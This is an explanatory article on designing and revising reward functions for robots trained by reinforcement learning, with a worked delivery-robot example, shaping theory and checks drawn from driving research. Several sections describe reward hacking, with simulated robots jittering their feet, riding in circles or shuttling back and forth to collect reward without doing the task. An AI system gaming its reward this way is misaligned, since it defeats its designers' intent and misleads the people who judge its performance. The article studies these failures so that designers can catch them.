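# Designing and revising reward functions for robots that learn, including robots that work near people

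## What a reward function does when a robot learns

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. The machine takes an action, a piece of code called the reward function scores the result with a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score over time. In robotics, a designer usually writes the reward function by hand, often in only a few lines. For a walking robot, it might add points for forward speed and subtract points for a fall. The designer doesn't need to specify how the robot should place its feet, because training favours whatever movements collect the most reward.

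Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, contrast learning from rewards with supervised learning, in which a person supplies examples labeled with the right answer. A reward carries less information because it rates the action the robot took without showing which other action would have been better. The robot therefore has to try alternatives before the algorithm can compare them. Rewards can also come late. In chess, the result comes only at the end of the game, and the algorithm then has to work out which earlier moves led to it.

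### States, actions and return

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment, such as its joint angles, its speed and the position of a nearby person. An action is a command the robot can carry out in that state. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action from what the robot senses. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to follow joystick commands. At each step, its policy receives 45 numbers, including the angle and speed of every joint, the direction of gravity and the commanded velocity, and outputs a target angle for each of the 12 joints. The reward is a weighted sum that increases when the robot keeps to the commanded velocity and decreases with slips, falls and high motor torque. An attempt ends after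 1,000 steps or when the robot falls. The policy uses no camera, so the 45 numbers cover only part of the state. For example, they don't include a wet patch on the floor, so the policy can respond to it only once a foot begins to slide.

A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one attempt. The reward function assigns a number to every step, and the sum of those numbers is the return. For an attempt of n steps:

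G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Chance affects every attempt, since floors vary, sensors are noisy and people move about. Training therefore aims to maximise the expected return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the mean of G over the trajectories that a policy produces from its usual starting points. A single reward therefore cannot be understood on its own. A step with a low reward may belong to the best available trajectory if it leads to higher rewards later, and a penalty deters a behaviour only if it outweighs what the robot gains from it.

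Many systems also discount later rewards. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours reward that comes soon. It can also change which behaviour is best. If one option gives a reward of 1 now and another gives 2 one step later, the first is better when γ is below 0.5 and the second is better when γ is above it. Even a γ close to 1 can shrink rewards quickly, because robots act many times a second and the discount applies at every step. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a car that acts every 0.1 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds away keeps a tenth of its value and a reward 45.8 seconds away keeps a hundredth. With γ = 0.999, it takes about 230 seconds for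 a reward to shrink to a tenth. Knox advises leaving discounting out of the definition of any task that has a natural end, partly because people do not appear to weigh outcomes in this way. The learning algorithm may still use a discount internally to help keep training stable.

### Training in simulation

This kind of learning takes a very large number of attempts, many of them bad, so engineers do most of it in simulation. *Physical AI* (2026) says that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical on a real robot because interaction is slow, resetting the robot is costly, equipment wears out and there are safety risks. A simulator can restart instantly and run thousands of copies at once. Naik and colleagues used 8,192 simulated robots, which together took 250 million steps in about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They then moved the policy to the real robot with no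 further training.

Learning directly on hardware is possible if the robot suits it. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot that can learn to walk in about an hour of physical experience. They gave it oversized motors to withstand random movement and chose a back-and-forth task so that nobody would have to carry it back to the start. Even so, its legs occasionally caught in the cables, and one leg broke during an experiment. The reward was the distance the robot had moved in a set direction. The robot does not track its own position, so an overhead camera had to supply it. In a simulator, the reward function can read the position from memory, along with quantities such as contact forces that a real robot may have no sensor for.

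The drawback of simulation is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated world and the real one. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, attribute it to friction, contact, flexible parts, batteries and wear, among other causes. They add that simulated people are typically simple agents with predefined movements and basic reactions to the robot. A policy can earn a high return by exploiting the simulator's errors. Lupu and colleagues' early policies for their small robot jittered its feet very rapidly, which moved it forward in the simulator but not on the floor. After correcting the simulator, they ran ten policies on the real robot. All ten walked, but the one that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot.

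A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics between attempts so that the policy cannot depend on one version of it. Naik and colleagues tested this on a wet vinyl sheet. Their robot fell in three of ten trials after training with a single friction value, and in none of ten after training with varied friction.

### The reward and the task metric

Training maximises the return, but the designer usually cares about something else, such as whether a parcel arrives and whether anybody gets hurt on the way. The designer judges the trained robot by a measure called the task metric. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, treat this metric as a score for a whole trajectory, for example 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 otherwise.

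Using the task metric as the reward often fails in practice, because a robot that starts out moving at random may never reach the goal, and every attempt then scores the same. Designers therefore tend to write a reward that gives more frequent guidance, but a robot can sometimes increase that reward without doing better on the task. A mild example comes from Naik and colleagues, who also trained their robot on simulated slopes. When they had it walk across the side of a real incline, it sometimes stopped halfway and stood there instead of finishing the crossing. They suggest that it may have learned this in simulation as a way of avoiding the penalty for falling.

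A reward that differs from the task metric can also be useful. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed this in a small simulated world, a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. They call the task metric fitness, and the agent gains one point of it for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many of them led to higher fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these included a penalty for thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some other reward functions made the absence of thirst so valuable that the agent was seldom thirsty but did badly on fitness.

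This result depends on the learner's limited lifetime. With unlimited time, the algorithm in the experiment would have discovered the use of water from the fitness score alone. In the time it had, a reward that differed from the fitness score led to a higher fitness score.

Singh and colleagues drew from this a general definition of the best reward function, which later authors call the reward design problem. Let F be the task metric and let A be the learning procedure, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the environment in which it trains. A(R) is then the policy that A produces under the reward function R. The designer looks for

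R∗ = arg max over R of E[F(τ)], where τ is a trajectory of the policy A(R)

The designer should choose the candidate reward function whose trained policy scores best on average on the task metric. The 2009 version scores the agent's entire life, including the time it spends learning, and averages over a range of environments. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead scores the policy obtained by training, which suits a robot that learns in simulation, where early falls do no damage.

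### The redesign loop

The formula states what the designer wants but gives no method for finding it. As Ma and colleagues set out the problem, the designer can consult the task metric only by submitting a policy to it, so each candidate reward function costs at least one training run. In practice, people work in a cycle, the redesign loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it in four steps:

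1. Propose a reward function.
2. Train a policy on it.
3. Evaluate how the policy behaves.
4. Revise the reward function, and repeat from step 2 as needed.

A person or a language model may revise the reward function. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the 24 experts had revised their latest one themselves, while *Eureka* uses a language model. Either way, one search runs inside another. In the inner search, the learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high return, and it may use hundreds of millions of steps. In the outer search, the designer looks for a reward function and sees only the resulting policies. With fast simulation, a run that used to take days can take 11 minutes, so a designer could revise the reward function and retrain the robot dozens of times in a working day.

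The third step is necessary because a robot can earn a high return without performing the task. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) attributes it to a mistake in specifying the task and not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which did find behaviour that the reward function rewards. The specification here includes the simulated environment as well as the reward. In the example of the jittering feet, the reward function rewarded forward movement, as the experimenters intended, and the fault was in the simulator's model of contact with the floor.

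### The delivery robot

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels along a 10-metre corridor where people walk in both directions and sometimes stop. The robot travels at 1 metre per second, and each trip has a 120-second limit. The robot's state includes its own position and the positions and speeds of the people around it. Ten times a second, the policy determines whether the robot moves and in which direction. The designer's task metric is the share of trips on which the parcel arrives within the limit and the robot touches nobody.

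Version 1 of the reward function has these terms:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot moves towards the goal | +1 per metre |
| The robot moves away from the goal | 0 |
| The robot arrives | +10 |
| The robot touches a person | −5 |

Arrival or contact ends the trip. If neither happens, the trip ends at 120 seconds with nothing added or subtracted.

A robot that drives straight to the far end without touching anyone receives 10 for the ten metres and 10 for arriving, for a return of 20. The trip takes about 10 seconds, or 100 steps. Because it has a natural end, the designer follows Knox's advice and does not discount the rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the arrival bonus would be worth only about 3.7 at the start of the trip, and less if the robot had to wait for somebody to pass.

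## Writing the first reward function

The delivery robot already has a task metric, its share of punctual deliveries without contact. It helps to code this metric before writing any reward, because the metric keeps the same scale across revisions of the reward function and the return does not. A policy with a return of 40 under one version may be worse than a policy that scored 15 under the previous version.

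*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared three reward functions for a simulated running robot. Two of them contained extra terms that added to the total reward, so the paper compared the policies only on the terms that all three shared.

Knox and colleagues repeat a standard textbook rule that a reward function should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. For example, a penalty for touching a person measures an outcome, while a penalty for leaving the middle of the corridor relies on a guess about how to avoid touching people, which fails when somebody is standing there. The second penalty is a form of shaping, which is extra reward that guides learning. Of the 19 driving papers they surveyed, 13 used shaping. They advise designers who want shaping to define it separately from the true reward and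 to report both returns.

### Sparse and dense reward

A sparse reward is given only on success, so it is usually 0 at every step until the robot completes the task and 1 when it does. A dense reward gives the robot feedback along the way, such as the distance it has gained since the last step. In version 1 of the delivery robot's reward, the arrival bonus is sparse and the per-metre reward is dense.

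A sparse reward stays close to the task metric, which leaves little room for mistakes in writing it, but a robot that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from it. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, never succeeded on a task named Unlock. A new method succeeded in 87.67% of attempts. It trains a population of policies and scores how nearly each trajectory satisfies a formal description of the task.

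The distance between the robot's first attempts and the goal seems to affect learning speed more than the delay before the reward does. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) derives this for a simplified learner. The remaining error shrinks exponentially if the untrained policy already ends near the target, but if it ends far away, the reward signal is exponentially weak and learning is much slower.

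Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared the options directly. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, with 30 runs for each of three reward functions:

- **Guiding reward:** minus the distance to the target at each step, or +1 when the fingertip is inside it.
- **Contact reward:** +1 for each step inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
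- **Minimum time:** −1 at every step until the fingertip comes almost to rest in the target, which ends the attempt.

Although the third reward function produces a number at every step, Vasan and colleagues class it as an extreme form of sparse reward, because the number never changes and the total depends only on how long the attempt lasts.

Policies learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward. But once trained, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also scored better on the guiding reward than the policies trained on it. The other policies had trouble bringing the arm to rest at the target, which neither of their reward functions required.

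These results hold only if the untrained robot occasionally reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues considered an average of ten hits in 20,000 steps sufficient, and adjusted the time limit of each attempt until their robots reached that rate. Four real robots then learned goal-reaching tasks from camera images within two to three hours, with a reward of −1 per step.

The delivery robot would fail this test. Suppose the untrained robot chooses forwards or backwards at random ten times a second, with a wall behind its starting point and nobody in the way. It would reach the far end on fewer than 1 trip in 100, and 20,000 steps are only about 17 trips, so the designer has a reason to add a dense term.

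A designer can also let an algorithm construct the dense term. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) keep the sparse reward and add a second term. They train a classifier to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. The added term is positive for state-action pairs that occur more often in successes, negative for pairs that occur more often in failures, and limited in size. They prove that the policy that maximises this combined reward also maximises the sparse one if the same action in the same state always has the same result. The method made fine-tuning of a large pretrained robot policy roughly twice as fast. It needs some successes to learn from, which a pretrained policy can usually supply.

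### A walking reward, term by term

Walking robots usually learn from dense rewards with many terms. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a compact one for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The robot receives a commanded velocity and has to follow it over slopes, stairs and obstacles. The reward at each step is the weighted sum of nine terms:

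| Term | What it computes | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), for horizontal velocity | 1 | Walking at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction |
| Angular velocity tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), for turning rate | 0.5 | Turning too much or too little |
| Linear velocity penalty | −(vertical velocity)² | 4 | Bouncing |
| Angular velocity penalty | −(roll and pitch rates)² | 0.05 | Rocking from side to side or front to back |
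| Joint motion | −(joint accelerations)² − (joint velocities)² | 0.001 | Jerky, flailing legs |
| Joint torques | −(torques)² | 0.00002 | Straining the motors |
| Action rate | −(rate of change of the target joint angles)² | 0.25 | Commands that jump from one step to the next |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Knocking parts of the robot against the terrain |
| Feet air time | sum over the feet of (seconds in the air − 0.5) | 2 | Shuffling with short steps |

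Each weight is also multiplied by the length of a step, 0.02 seconds, so the numbers in the table are rates per second. The first two terms measure how well the robot does the task, and the other seven concern how it walks. The exponential keeps each tracking term between 0 and 1. If the command is 1 metre per second, the first term is 1 when the robot matches it, 0.37 when it moves at half that speed and 0.02 when it stands still.

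The weights are hard to compare at a glance because the quantities have different units. The torque penalty can be large despite its tiny weight, because torques are large numbers and the term squares them. If all 12 joints work at 40 newton metres, the penalty comes to 0.38, more than a third of the reward for perfect speed. One collision subtracts only a thousandth of that reward, so the collision term can have had little effect on its own.

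Rudin and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots for under 20 minutes. The policies always settled into a trot, but often with a dragging leg or the body too high or too low. None of the nine reward terms measures body height. After the team tuned the weights, a policy went up and down stairs on the real robot. They capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second because the robot's terrain map was imperfect.

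The reward function worked unchanged for another model of ANYmal and for one with an arm. The much lighter Unitree A1 was trained with smaller torque penalties, and the two-legged Cassie walked only with an added reward for standing on one foot.

### Using fewer terms

Humanoid robots fall more easily, and their reward functions have tended to gain terms. *FALCON* (2025), which trains humanoids to work while outside forces pull on them, reuses terms from earlier work and adds others, including penalties on the hip angles (weight 2.5), the ankle roll (2) and two aspects of the stance (5 each). By comparison, tracking the commanded forward speed has a weight of 2.

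In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) say that reward functions have traditionally often had more than 20 terms, and that this makes the weights hard to tune and the training brittle. They added a term only when they found it necessary and ended with fewer than ten. The robot earns reward for following the commanded velocity, lifting its feet to a set height and each time step on which it has not fallen. It loses reward for extreme joint positions, crossing or twisting its feet, tilting its torso and changing its actions abruptly. The penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, so that they do not hold back its early learning.

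With this reward, two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned in simulation to walk on rough ground and withstand pushes after 15 minutes of training on a single graphics card. Seo and colleagues then ran the policies on both real robots. A real G1 also lifted a box and danced for more than two minutes, using policies trained with a similarly short reward from earlier work for imitating human motion. These were demonstrations without success rates, so they show that a short reward function can produce a policy that works on hardware, but not how reliably it works.

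This recipe has about as many terms as the one for ANYmal, so it is short only for a humanoid. Other parts of the training also do some of the reward function's work. An attempt ends as soon as the torso touches the ground, and the algorithm learns from mirrored copies of the robot's experience, which encourages an even gait. *OmniRetarget* (2025) uses only five reward terms, and its policies transferred to a real humanoid without further tuning. The robot imitates reference motions that are already clean, so the reward does not need extra terms to compensate for their errors.

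A short reward can also suit what the robot is able to measure. The ANYmal reward needs the robot's true velocity, which a simulator knows and a real robot can only estimate. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, built a humanoid reward on acceleration, which an onboard sensor measures directly. Its main term, in simplified form, is

a(2g − a) / a²ₘₐₓ

where a is the robot's acceleration, g the acceleration it needs to reach the commanded speed, and aₘₐₓ a fixed limit. The term is highest when a equals g and exactly zero when the robot stands still, so the robot has to start moving to earn anything from it. At a steady walk the acceleration is also about zero, and a second term then rewards the robot for holding its speed, which it estimates by adding up its past accelerations. The weights are 10 for acceleration, 5 for holding speed and 2 for the penalty on a fall, alongside some smaller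 terms for posture and smoothness. Both simulated humanoids learned to walk from 12 to 14 minutes of experience. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tried this on hardware, where they expect sensor errors to build up in the speed estimate.

### Version 1 of the delivery robot

Version 1 pays 1 point per metre towards the goal and takes nothing off for moving away, and a direct delivery earns 20.

Suppose that the robot instead drives forwards for a metre, backs up for a metre and repeats this until the time runs out. In 120 seconds it earns 60 points for driving 60 metres forwards and loses nothing for reversing the same distance. Shuttling back and forth therefore earns three times as much as delivering the parcel, and a competent learning algorithm will tend to find it.

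A robot whose state included the time could earn an even higher return, 75, by shuttling back and forth for most of the trip and arriving at the last moment, after driving 65 metres forwards and 55 backwards. It would satisfy the task metric but get in people's way for two minutes. The delivery robot cannot plan this because its state does not include the time.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

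In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that designers of self-driving cars often measure progress by distance travelled or by speed, which rewards a car even when it drives away from its destination. If the delivery robot received 1 point per metre travelled, it could collect 120 points by driving 120 metres in circles.

Version 2 fixes this by rewarding net progress. It subtracts 1 point for each metre the robot moves away from the goal and leaves the other terms unchanged. A metre forwards and a metre back now cancel, so shuttling earns 0 points and arriving still earns 20.

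### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. For the delivery robot it could be the number of metres it has advanced along the corridor. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward

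F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that a policy which is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse. The potential works like height on a hillside. Climbing earns points and descending costs the same number, so without discounting a round trip earns nothing. The payment in version 1 lacks this property and does not have the form of F.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a whole attempt. In an attempt of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, they are

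γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each line contains a term that cancels one in the next. The sum collapses like a telescope, and only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For an attempt of N steps, the return with shaping is

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on where the robot starts, so it is the same for every policy. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the middle term disappears. Every policy then loses the same amount of reward, and their ranking doesn't change. This holds for each trajectory, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random. The whole ranking is preserved, not just the top policy, which matters because training rarely finds the best one.

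Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who wants to use one therefore needs to know something about the particular task.

The theorem allows any potential, but a good one helps more. Klassen (2016) explains in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the ideal potential of a state is the highest expected return available from it, since the robot then only has to look one step ahead. This return is unknown before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. One of the original experiments used a grid on which each step subtracts 1 point and a move succeeds 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps left, and the estimate was minus that number. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*,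 proved that for several common algorithms the extra reward has the same effect on learning as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value. Shaping of this form in effect gives the learner a first guess that experience can correct.

On a complex robot, the benefit of potential-based shaping is smaller than the theory might suggest. Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with three shaping terms, for body angle, height and joints, used either directly or as potentials. Over ten runs each, the potentials sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to the choice of weights, which made them easier to tune. When used directly, the terms seemed to make the policy favour good posture over following commands.

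Jeon and colleagues also departed from the theorem. They found training unstable with the discount factor in F, so they set γ to 1 there and kept it at 0.99 in the learning algorithm. The potentials in the sum then no longer cancel completely, and a hundredth of the new state's potential remains as ordinary reward at each step. The theorem's guarantee therefore no longer holds.

### Endings with different potentials

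The proof needs the middle term, γᴺΦ(s_N), to be the same for every policy. Without discounting, every ending must have the same potential. With discounting, the potential at every ending must be zero, because otherwise the term also depends on how long the attempt lasted.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can make a robot prefer the worse of two endings. In its example, the robot can reach either ending from the same state. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the robot prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt stops, even if it stops because time ran out.

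Version 2 breaks the condition. Its payment for net progress is F with γ = 1 and the metres advanced as the potential. That potential is 10 at the far end of the corridor, 5 when a trip ends in contact halfway, and 0 when the robot has waited at the start until the time ran out. The robot that touches somebody halfway keeps the 5 points it earned on the way, and they cancel the penalty:

| How the trip ends | Arrival and contact terms only | Version 2 | Potential set to zero at every ending |
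|---|---|---|---|
| The robot arrives | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| It touches a person after 5 metres | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| It waits at the start until the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It waits after 5 metres until the limit | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under version 2, a robot that bumps into somebody halfway gets the same return as one that never sets out, and a robot that bumps into somebody after 8 metres gets 3 points more. To correct this, the designer would have to subtract all the progress points earned during a trip on its last step, however the trip ends. The robot would still receive a point for each metre while it was driving, and the returns would match the first column again. The designer has only checked that the robot no longer gains by shuttling, and leaves version 2 as it is.

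## Checking a reward function before training

Version 2 of the delivery robot's reward gives a higher return to a robot that bumps into somebody after 8 metres than to one that never sets out. The designer could find this fault before any training, by writing down the two trips and adding up their rewards. Knox and colleagues put together eight checks for faults of this kind and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars:

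| Check | What the designer looks for | Version 2 of the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of doing the task, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | Fails: the robot keeps its progress points after a contact |
| Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the returns rank the other way | Fails: contact after 8 metres earns 3, staying put earns 0 |
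| Indifference point | An unacceptable accident rate at which acting still earns as much as staying still | Fails: the rate is 100% |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that raises the return, usually seen in a trained policy | Unknown before training |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter to people but have no term | Warning: no term for the force of a contact or for blocking the way |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Warning: progress and arrival both pay for reaching the far end |
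| Trial-and-error design | Tuning of the reward until one learning algorithm does well | None so far |
| Incomplete description | No stated ending conditions, discount factor or step length | None: the designer has stated them all |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward function is faulty, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

Knox and colleagues studied in detail eight of the 13 driving papers that used shaping. None of the eight kept the shaping separate from the true reward or guaranteed that it was harmless. One penalised every lane change, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave its full reward function, discount factor,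 ending conditions and step length.

### Comparing two trajectories

A reward function ranks trajectories by their returns. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the better one should have the higher return. If it doesn't, the reward function has a fault, which is serious if people strongly prefer the trajectory with the lower return. Knox calls comparing trajectories in this way the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward function.

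Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine driving reward functions, and seven gave the car that crashes a higher return. One of the seven was written for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is among the seven. It adds 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage, which equals the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway gets a return of about 501, and a car that stays parked gets 0. Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of the route and the car's speed, but no plausible values would give the parked car the higher return.

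Penalties for lost time can produce the same fault. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that finds an obstacle in its path and scores higher by hitting it than by waiting, because the penalty for waiting keeps growing. Suppose the delivery robot's designer wanted faster deliveries and subtracted 0.1 points at every step. The robot would then lose 120 points by waiting at the start until the time limit, but only 5 by touching somebody halfway, after 5 seconds.

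A designer can make the same comparison with the task metric. The delivery robot's metric is 0 both for a trip that ends in a contact and for one that never begins. A designer who thinks a contact is worse than an undelivered parcel has to record the contact rate separately.

Software can search for bad trajectories the designer has not thought of. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward function as a small set of states with rules for moving between them and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A program then tests statements such as "other rewards can never make up for the penalty for a collision". If a statement is false, the program returns a counterexample, which the designer can use to correct the reward.

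### Indifference points

A reward function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still make a very risky drive worthwhile. The indifference point measures this. It is the accident rate q at which acting and staying still have the same expected return:

G(still) = (1 − q) × G(success) + q × G(accident)

Solving for q gives

q = [G(success) − G(still)] / [G(success) − G(accident)]

At any accident rate below q, the robot earns more on average by acting than by staying still.

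Two of the nine driving rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, including one for turning at intersections. That reward subtracts 0.01 at each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of 0.8 for a successful turn, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for standing still until a 20-second limit. The indifference point, the crash rate at which turning and standing still have the same average return, is 1.8/10.9, or about 16.5%. A car that crashed on one turn in seven would still have a higher average return than one that never moved. Some of the paper's scenarios allow 60 seconds, which lowers the return for standing still to −3. If a successful turn still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point rises to about 35%, even though the reward function is the same.

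Knox and colleagues compared these indifference points with estimated crash rates for American drivers. The law allows 16- and 17-year-olds to drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, so the crash rate of drunk drivers of that age is a rough upper limit on what society accepts. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions had its indifference point at about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the estimated rate for those drunk teenagers.

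For the delivery robot, let c be the penalty for touching a person. Under version 2, a successful trip earns 20, standing still earns 0 and contact halfway earns 5 − c. The indifference point is therefore

q = 20 / (15 + c)

| Penalty c | Return for contact halfway | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100% of trips |
| 50 | −45 | 31% |
| 185 | −180 | 10% |
| 1,985 | −1,980 | 1% |
| 199,985 | −199,980 | 0.01%, or 1 trip in 10,000 |

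Raising the penalty for contact from 5 to 50 still leaves driving worthwhile for a robot that touches somebody on 31% of its trips. A designer who would accept one contact in 10,000 trips needs a penalty of about 200,000.

A penalty of 200,000 points is hard to judge. Knox and colleagues suggest stating every term in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. American government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If the delivery robot's 20 points stood for a profit of $2, a penalty of 200,000 points would put the cost of an average contact at $20,000.

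### What an indifference point predicts

Under version 2, the robot loses nothing by letting people pass as long as it arrives within the limit, so the best policy avoids any contact that waiting can prevent, even with a penalty of 5. The indifference point therefore does not predict how often the trained robot will have accidents.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars by letting them drive among copies of themselves. A car earned 0.25 points for each waypoint, with up to eight waypoints in an episode. At the strictest setting, it lost 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second. Counting only these terms and a single episode, a successful drive earns 2, a crash halfway earns −1 and a parked car earns 0, so driving scores better than parking as long as fewer than two in three drives end in a crash. Yet the better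 of their two models had only 16 collisions with vehicles and pedestrians across three sets of test routes, and other drivers caused several of these. Gigaflow, an earlier system with similar reward terms, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

A lenient penalty matters most when the robot cannot be both safe and successful. Suppose a group of people blocks the corridor halfway and does not move. If the delivery robot waits until the limit, it keeps the 5 points it has earned. If it pushes past, it either ends with 20 points or touches somebody and ends with 5 − c. Pushing past has the higher expected reward when the risk of contact is below 75% with a penalty of 5, or below 23% with a penalty of 50. A designer should work out the indifference point for difficult situations as well as for the start of the trip.

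Heavy collision penalties can prevent learning, because an untrained policy collides so often that standing still gives a better return. Knox and colleagues say the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use shaping with a guarantee. They add that the right penalty for learning depends on the robot's current skill and would generally have to rise as the robot improves, whereas the true reward function describes the task and should stay the same. They suggest setting a fixed true penalty to match the risk people accept, and training with a smaller penalty that grows until it reaches the true one. They did not test this on driving, though Seo and colleagues trained their humanoids with penalties that grew in a similar way.

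Some learning algorithms can also undo a large penalty by clipping every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, and Knox warns designers to check for this. Clipping would cut the delivery robot's penalty from 200,000 to 1 and its arrival bonus from 10 to 1. The robot would then earn about 11 for a delivery and about 4 for a contact halfway, so a contact would again earn more than standing still.

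### Missing attributes

If no term measures an outcome, that outcome has a weight of zero, and the robot will learn to sacrifice it for the smallest gain in reward. Abouelazm and colleagues found nine driving papers whose reward functions left out passenger comfort. They also criticise the common practice of subtracting a fixed amount for any collision, because a slow bump then gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The delivery robot's reward has this flaw, since it subtracts 5 points both for brushing somebody's sleeve and for knocking somebody over.

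Stop signs provide a recent example. The map that Sisask and colleagues used did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they gave the cars no penalty for driving past either. In tests on another simulator's routes, the cars often failed to stop at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations:

- In 62%, no other vehicle was at the intersection or the car did not need to interact with it.
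- In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The cars had evidently learned to avoid most collisions at these intersections. The rule requires a stop even when the road looks clear, but the reward function didn't measure whether the cars stopped.

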